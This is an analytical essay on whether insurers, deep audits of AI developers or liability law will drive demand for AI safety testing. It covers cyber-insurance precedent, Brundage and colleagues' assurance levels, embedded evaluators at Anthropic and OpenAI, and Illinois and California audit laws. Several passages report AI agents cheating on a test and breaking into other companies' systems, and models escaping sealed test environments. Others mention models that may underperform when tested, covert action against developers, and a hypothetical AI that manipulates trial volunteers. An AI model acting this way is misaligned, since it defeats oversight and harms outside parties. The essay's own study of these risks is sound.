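International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020 after hackers got an administrator's username and password. When it applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022, it disclosed the attack and said it had improved its security. According to *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, the application asked whether the company required multi-factor authentication "for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes.

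The policy began on 4 April. In May ransomware struck ICS again, and Travelers investigated. In July it asked a federal court to cancel the policy, alleging that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, which controls traffic between its network and the internet, and not for its servers. Travelers said it would not have sold the policy if it had known this, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). In August the companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start and agreed that it would cover no past, present or future claims, Insurance Journal reported.

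Because ICS gave in, the court never decided whether its answer was false. Taft thought Travelers might have struggled in court. The question didn't mention servers, and ICS had installed the control in at least one place. An ambiguous question measures security poorly, but it can still give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

The threat of losing cover might make companies check their systems before answering the insurer's questions, but it also reduces the insurer's need to check them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom claim in a year, and an inspection costs $5,000. Inspecting every customer in advance would cost $5 million. Inspecting only the 20 that claim would cost $100,000, and the insurer could refuse to pay any whose answers were false. The cheaper approach protects the insurer fairly well, but the inspections come too late to prevent the attacks.

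AI companies may soon face similar disputes over test results. In September 2026 an interviewer for Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* said underwriters were now asking for evaluation results, records of bias tests and model cards, in which developers summarise what a model is for and how well it performs. The interviewer was talking to David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, and didn't say how many underwriters asked for these or whether any two wanted the same tests. If each customer chooses its own evaluation, insurers can all ask for results without creating a standard.

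The interviewer asked when such an answer could become a warranty, a promise in the policy that lets the insurer refuse a claim if the promise proves untrue. Halbreich advised companies to negotiate wording under which a false statement matters only if it was important and the company knew it was false. He also wanted policies to rule out cancellation over mistakes in the application. He added that a risk manager can more easily vouch for what rules a company has than for whether people follow them.

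This is sensible legal advice, but it could leave insurers with worse evidence. Suppose an airline reports that its agent answers 97% of refund questions correctly, but the figure falls to 91% after the developer updates the model. After an accident, the insurer might argue that the airline misled it. The airline would be safer saying only that it had a procedure for testing its agents. That statement would probably stay true, but an underwriter couldn't use it to compare the airline with anyone else. If the insurer or an independent laboratory ran the tests, the airline would have less to misstate, but someone would have to pay for them.

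### What Trout's reply changes

Trout agrees with the sceptics about several of these failures. He accepts that cyber insurers' lawyers have sometimes kept forensic findings even from the companies that were attacked, and thinks only government can fix this, through disclosure rules and clearer liability. But he argues that cyber insurers have recently started to solve their information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and get more information from large cloud providers. They have also agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack.

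Trout gives no figures showing that customers of insurers that scan suffer fewer breaches. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, is more pessimistic in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It argues that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure for verification. Both could be partly right. A scan from outside can find an out-of-date public server, but it would probably miss an internal account without multi-factor authentication, the sort of gap Travelers alleged at ICS.

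For some AI systems, testing from outside should work better. An insurer can put thousands of questions to an airline's chatbot, as a passenger would, and repeat them whenever the model changes. Trout points out that such tests are far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Being able to test this way weakens the objections that insurers lack past claims and that the technology changes too fast, at least for products open to the public. Outside testing helps less with an agent that works inside a company, where the insurer needs the customer's permission and probably its records.

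Even with a good test, an insurer doesn't know how much a wrong answer will cost. To find out, it must compare test scores with later losses, which may stay secret. Schwarcz and Wolff add that a victim may never learn that AI was involved, for example when a hacker used it to write malware. They accept that self-driving cars are easier to insure, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. Trout thinks it critical that insurers standardise and share data on AI incidents. The shortage of data therefore remains a problem, though for many AI risks it comes from secrecy rather than from the risks being new.

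Trout also defends crude pricing, saying that cyber insurance is profitable because company size and industry predict total claims well enough. But according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, insurers repeatedly set the wrong prices and often drained their reserves as they learned. Abraham himself now expects AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put the American cyber market at $16.5 billion and call it thriving. Even if Trout is right, neither profits nor growth shows that customers became safer, because an insurer can build a large business by predicting losses that it does little to prevent.

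Trout's better argument is that even crude premiums rise with activity. If an airline's premium depends on how many questions its AI agent answers, going from 100,000 to 200,000 a year doubles the premium. That might discourage the airline from using the agent more widely, but it would not give the airline a reason to choose an agent that makes one error in 10,000 answers over one that makes one in 1,000. Crude pricing could therefore slow the spread of AI without creating demand for tests.

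The sceptics seem partly wrong about competition. The spread of multi-factor authentication shows that competition doesn't always stop insurers raising their requirements together. But they did so after heavy losses, when cover was expensive and customers had less choice. People interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues said the difficult market was making insurers reconsider how much information to demand. Cyber cover began to get cheaper again in 2023, which gives customers more freedom to refuse insurers' demands. A cheap requirement such as multi-factor authentication can probably survive this better than a costly inspection. AI insurers might therefore agree to ask whether a company has tried to make its system misbehave long before they agree on how to score the results.

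The sceptics' strongest argument is that competing insurers will spend too little on research. Trout largely accepts this, so he wants AI companies to form a mutual that insures them all against catastrophes, and wants government to make them do it if they don't act themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require incident reports, audits and tests now than wait for insurers to organise.

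## The case for deep audits of AI developers

Questioning an airline's chatbot, however extensively, won't reveal whether the developer of the underlying model protects it from theft or uses a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that a standard set of tests run from outside the company can't verify a developer's claims about safety. Auditors would also have to read confidential records, interview staff and learn how the company makes decisions.

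Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors set out this position in January 2026. AIUC helps fund Brundage's institute, AVERI, and stands to gain if audits make AI easier to insure. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate developers' models and would probably get more work from such audits. Not every co-author endorses every claim in the paper.

### What a test from outside misses

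Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, the theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

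A correct test result can still be misleading. Developers usually have many versions of a model, including test builds, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good score for the public version is no evidence about the others, and even for the public version, it soon goes out of date.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help someone who splits the same request into innocent-looking pieces. A developer may secure its public service but fail to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

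Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and management. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained an undisclosed model. The researchers expect outside tests to become less informative over time, because developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, and future models may deliberately underperform when tested.

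Two pieces of work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, support the argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had cited. A battery of tests would not have caught this, because it scores the model and doesn't check the company's reasoning from its evidence to a claim of safety. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities in this system, which OpenAI's customers never use.

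### Four levels of assurance

Audits can vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much confidence a reader can place in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | Deception it could withstand |
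|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | None; auditors mostly take the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; full safety documents; interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this product | Selective reporting of good results, but not sophisticated fraud |
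| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Determined cheating by a company with large resources, unless it uses a completely new method |

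A developer might secretly train a powerful model for its own use. An AAL-1 auditor examines one named system and would not come across the secret one. An AAL-2 auditor sees some records of computing power but assumes that the company isn't lying, so could easily miss the secret model. AAL-3 auditors account for all large uses of computing power, so they should notice a big training run. AAL-4 auditors should notice even a fairly small run, including one the developer has tried to hide.

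Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best. AAL-4 would suit the highest-stakes cases, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an AI safety agreement.

When the paper appeared, the most rigorous audits reached only AAL-1. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and the few with privileged access typically had it for only days or weeks. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, though it noted that much of Anthropic's evidence was already public. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2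 could be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027, in each case only with investment.

An evaluation from June 2026 suggests that practice was still near the bottom of this scale. OpenAI gave METR (2026) two versions of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

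### One company at a time, or a common scale

A deep audit focuses on a particular company's problems. If interviews at one developer suggest that its models are poorly protected, the auditors may spend months on that. At another, they may spend the time on AI agents that work inside the company. Even if both reports are excellent, an underwriter couldn't use them to decide which developer is the better risk. A standard battery of tests allows that comparison, but only for the things it measures.

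Brundage and colleagues try to combine standard procedures with room for auditors' judgment. Auditors would start from common criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence. These criteria might come from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. Auditors would follow the same steps, record their work so that another auditor could repeat it, and state the scope and assurance level in a standard report. Within that framework, they could choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when something looked wrong.

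Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier audits. The levels don't supply such criteria, because two AAL-2 audits may be equally trustworthy and still measure different things. One developer might promise only to consider safety before each release, while another promises to stop a release when a model passes a stated danger threshold. Both could pass an audit of their promises. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well. They also propose measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how far an audit's result depends on the auditor.

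A battery of tests could be part of an audit. Under AAL-1, auditors run their own private sets of tests, and under AAL-2 they also repeat a sample of the company's. If all auditors used the same set for part of the work, an underwriter would get some comparable scores along with the deeper findings.

The closest example of this in practice is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI using the same process, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. This shows that competing developers will accept a common examination that uses confidential information. But the exercise was a one-month pilot and covered only the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions.

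OpenAI has also tried to influence the common rules. In May it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design outside tests and is meant to inform emerging standards. OpenAI's experience is useful, but any developer has an interest in how outsiders examine it.

### Where the demand would come from

Brundage and colleagues want insurers, investors and customers to create much of the demand for audits. An insurer could, for example, charge an airline less if its AI agent ran on an audited model. Customers would save money too, since a hundred of them could rely on one audit instead of each investigating the developer. A customer that was sued could cite the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

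They don't think this will be enough. They describe pressure from customers, investors and insurers as a stopgap until formal requirements exist, and see legal mandates as a hedge in case the market fails. They also expect insurance to help more with the everyday risks of using AI than with the far more uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

Insurers need audits to tell careful developers from careless ones, but developers have little reason to pay for a deep audit until insurers reward it. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to help by quickly approving or rejecting insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from their policies, so that businesses know which risks they carry. Governments could also refuse to buy from frontier developers that lack insurance that explicitly covers AI.

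### Outside investigators after the July incident

In 2026, accidents did more than insurers to get AI developers to give outside investigators access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigate.

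The investigators initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong. He also said that the field had no good way to understand what large groups of AI agents were doing or trying to do. More days at OpenAI would have eased the problem of unreliable analysis, but even unlimited access would not have given the investigators a good way to understand large groups of agents.

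Outside testing caused incidents of its own. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of cybersecurity test environments that should have been sealed and into other organisations' real systems. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. OpenAI blamed the tests' configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities.

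Such tests may use a model with weakened safeguards, because the evaluator wants to know the worst it could do. Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator's mistakes more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments, mainly to prevent leaks and theft, and these incidents are another reason to do so. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a vendor's blog post, says Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators. These requirements seem sensible, though small evaluators may struggle to afford them.

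### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and have roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a low-tech way to achieve the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require. American regulators already use this approach at large banks and nuclear plants. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

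Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The terms Anthropic gave METR in October look much stronger. Six METR employees got desks, company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. Customer data, legally privileged communications and the design of the models are generally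 off limits.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic has three tiers of outside access. Groups on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

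METR's access resembles AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale in some ways, but the arrangement as a whole does not meet that level. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, full access to every model and an outside body that can inspect the audit itself.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

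On 16 November it announced agreements with four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
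- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI differ from METR's at Anthropic. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can ask for others. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

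The blogger welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

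That reply is fair, but the lack of standards also makes the results hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders different access, and each company's terms also vary by evaluator. If METR criticises Anthropic more harshly than Apollo criticises OpenAI, Anthropic may be less safe, or METR may have seen more. Insurers had no visible part in either company's programme. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord, and both programmes followed months of public alarm.

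### Objections and replies

Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. By Trout's estimates, a year's catastrophe cover might cost one of them $50 million, and a $1 million audit would add only 2% to that. The objection is stronger for start-ups, because some might give up on launching a product. Brundage and colleagues reply that lower-risk companies could have lighter audits and that automation may reduce the cost, though they admit that auditors may spend the savings on more thorough tests.

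Expertise is harder to buy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full time, including roughly 21 to 50 at METR. Six people at Anthropic would be at least 12% of METR's staff, and METR has also promised two assessments at OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

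Brundage and colleagues propose training academics as auditors and letting specialists work under large professional firms. They point out that product-testing laboratories multiplied once enough customers wanted them. This could plausibly work over a decade, but they want AAL-2 audits soon, and a sudden requirement could produce many shallow audits. They acknowledge this danger and recommend tracking how many competent auditors exist before raising demand.

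Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or information that helps criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest company-issued computers, secure rooms, and dividing the most sensitive material among auditors. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. METR (2026) has already done something similar. It read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

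An underwriter may find a summary insufficient and could demand the full audit report as a condition of cover. The developer might resist because the report could be used against it in court, which is also why companies avoid written reports after a data breach. Brundage and colleagues note, however, that a favourable audit could help the developer in court.

The remaining objection is that an audit could make people feel safer than they are. The public has long thought that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when it offers only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, what the auditors couldn't check, and which changes would make its conclusions out of date. Ideally, an audit's approval would lapse automatically after such a change.

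Clear labels help only if the evidence behind them is sound. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that test results meant much outside the settings where researchers had tested the model. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex. Even if an auditor with full access confirmed that a developer ran its tests honestly and reported every result, the tests might still be poor predictors of how the model will behave in use.

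## The case that only law creates the demand

Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for what its chatbot said. If the tribunal had agreed and other courts had followed, an airline would owe nothing to customers its chatbot misled, whether it misled one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Insurers would have no claims to pay, so they would have no reason to test the chatbots, and airlines would have no reason to buy the insurance.

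People who think only law creates the demand for proof of safety argue that insurers care only about harm that someone has to pay for, and that developers buy only the audits that someone requires.

### Insurance without liability

A panel that advised California's governor suggested that encouraging insurance could lead companies to put more weight on public safety. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI replied in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* that insurance "likely will not work without liability" (Weil and Arnold, 2025).

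Making insurance compulsory wouldn't solve this. Developers might still escape liability because existing law has gaps, a new law shields them, federal law overrides state law, or nobody enforces the rules. Suppose victims recover money for only 1% of the harm an insured developer causes. A safeguard that prevents $50 million of expected harm a year would then save the insurer $500,000 a year. The insurer would have no reason to offer a bigger discount than that, however good its tests are.

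The argument fits harm to bystanders better than harm to customers. An airline loses money if its AI agent pays refunds the airline doesn't owe, and it might insure against that even if nobody could sue. It can also make the developer responsible by contract. Weil and Arnold would give companies wide freedom to divide liability among themselves, except for harm to outsiders, who never get to negotiate.

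They also doubt that outside assessments would achieve much on their own. They point out that the science of climate change has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this was far from enough to change fossil-fuel companies' incentives. They think a price on carbon would have done more. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI system well enough to tax it in advance, so they want courts to make developers pay for harm after it happens.

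### What courts would reward

Liability can create demand for tests without creating demand for good ones. Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil compares this with a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil thinks a developer that ran all the usual evaluations would probably escape liability if a criminal got round its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if the engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

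Negligence law could push developers towards a common set of tests, because running the same tests as everyone else protects them in court. But it gives them little reason to run a harder test, or to hold back a model that did badly on a test nobody else uses.

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer then couldn't escape liability by showing that it had passed the usual tests, so it would want tests that helped it prevent harm.

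Even strict liability fails if a catastrophe costs more than the developer and its insurers can pay. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, in cases that could easily have been far worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, struggles to find volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the company pay for their injuries and for the risk of a much larger disaster.

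How well this works depends on how common such near misses are. Punitive damages spread over the near misses could account for a catastrophe costing up to the most insurance a developer can get, multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. If a developer could buy at most $20 billion of cover, punitive damages could account for $20 trillion of harm with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $200 billion with ten. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

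A court would also have to estimate how large a disaster the developer had risked, and regulators would need similar estimates to decide how much insurance to require. Weil wants researchers to develop methods for making these estimates. His proposals would create demand for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they can't work well until good tests exist.

### Audits in state and European law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, offers auditors official recognition but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The table compares the Illinois Act with the signed Californian text from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

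| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Auditors that want state recognition |
| Who may audit | A competent outside party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | Auditors that meet criteria for expertise and independence, which a state agency must write by 1 January 2028 |
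| Against what criteria | The Act's own duties, such as following a published safety framework | Benchmarks and methods that each auditor proposes to the agency |
| What becomes public | A summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, within 30 days | The agency's criteria; auditors also report on their methods to the agency and legislature each year |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | The agency can suspend or end an auditor's recognition |

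Both laws let a company pay its own auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Neither names a battery of tests.

In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follows it. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control, so a chatbot that invents refund rules would not qualify.

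Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another promises them at 80% of a different set. If each keeps its promise, both can pass the audit, and an underwriter couldn't tell from that which developer was safer. Developers could still come to use the same set of tests, because each framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but someone would first have to write a standard that included such a set.

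The Act should still give insurers useful information. Auditors must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act and assess its internal controls in detail. Any underwriter could then read the published report for free. Developers can remove trade secrets and security information from the report, but must generally describe what they removed and why.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just met the revenue threshold. It is also about the least that Brundage and colleagues expect an audit with moderate assurance to cost, so a developer might lose little money by skipping its first audit, though skipping it again would cost more. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. Victims can't sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

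New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, use much the same definitions and thresholds as the Illinois Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither requires an annual outside audit. A developer in New York therefore faces no penalty for going without an auditor. The older laws mostly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

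The European Union goes further than New York on outside testing. Developers can use its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip outside testing if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code describes kinds of tests but doesn't require a standard set. Developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, and they publish summaries only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. A developer that breaks the AI Act itself can be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

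### What California took out

SB 813 originally gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. The March 2025 version would have made developers immune from civil claims for harm caused by an AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version would instead have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

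In April 2025, Weil and Arnold warned against protecting companies from lawsuits in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. They thought this would be historically unusual and would greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take any precaution that the law didn't expressly require. They have a good case, because a developer would want the certificate that gave it immunity, but would then have little financial reason to care whether the tests behind it worked.

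The legislature also considered a version that would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI audits, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law contains neither the protection from lawsuits nor the state standards. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives developers a modest reason to commission one.

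The law could still lead to common tests. The state agency must bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, and it must try to make audits comparable. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

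A companion law on registering AI auditors, AB 1405, took its final form on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The 2025 version would have required auditors to enroll with the state and meet minimum standards when they carried out audits under state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the bill as it stood in March 2026, also lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for reporting misconduct. Rules like these may make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't bring auditors any customers until another law requires an audit.

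### A voluntary accord in Washington

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (CNA, 2026). On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force to set dates. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to announce by then how they would stop models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

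On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it had the standards. The standards are also internal, so they could differ between companies, and the timetable sets no date for a common set of tests.

The accord counts against the view that only law creates demand, because the companies promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois will require it. METR was already working inside Anthropic by then, and no law required that either. But the promises followed months of public alarm over AI incidents, and the companies can abandon them without breaking the law, so an insurer could not count on getting the same evidence every year.

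David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House task force, has suggested that directors-and-officers insurance, which protects a company's leaders from having to pay claims themselves, could give the accord some force. An insurer could in some circumstances use an internal report of a safety problem, made under the accord, to deny those leaders cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

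Suppose an engineer reports that an AI agent keeps getting out of its test environment, and the board does nothing. The agent later causes serious damage, and shareholders sue the directors. The insurer points to the engineer's report and refuses to pay. Directors who could lose their own money would have a strong reason to act on such reports.

They would also have a reason to discourage people from making them, much as lawyers have discouraged written reports after data breaches. Sacks's idea also depends on liability, since a director whom nobody can sue doesn't need the insurance.

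### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

A government could create demand more directly by requiring AI companies to carry insurance. Trout, whose employer AIUC arranges AI insurance, thinks the results would depend heavily on how the government wrote the requirement.

He expects little from a broad, shallow mandate, under which many developers and deployers would have to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each against a wide range of harms, and insurers could write exclusions. Several insurers would probably compete for the business. Most would make only a modest effort to price each risk in advance, preferring to sell policies and learn from the claims. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would have little reason to demand more care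 than its parent already takes.

Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes, but each would need at least $2 billion of cover. Insurers could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of biological weapons. Captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not count, and any insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

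Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million per developer. The mandate could therefore stop AI development because nobody could buy the cover. To avoid this, he would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. A mutual would be cheaper because it returns surpluses to its members. Developers could also lend it their engineers.

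Trout's plan could easily lead to a standard battery of tests, though he doesn't propose one. A single insurer would examine every frontier developer and could lose billions if it misjudged one. It would want to compare developers, so it would have good reason to run the same tests on each. A developer that refused the tests could lose its insurance and therefore its right to operate.

This power to refuse would probably matter more than discounts. The firm in the earlier example has $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $20 million safeguard would halve that chance. If the firm had $2 billion of cover, priced at the expected loss, the safeguard would cut its premium by only $1 million and its own expected loss by $5 million, so the firm would not install it. An insurer that made the safeguard a condition of cover could change that decision at once.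 A discount might also work if the premium were 10% of the limit, or $200 million a year, but the discount would have to be a little over $15 million, and the insurer would want good evidence before giving it.

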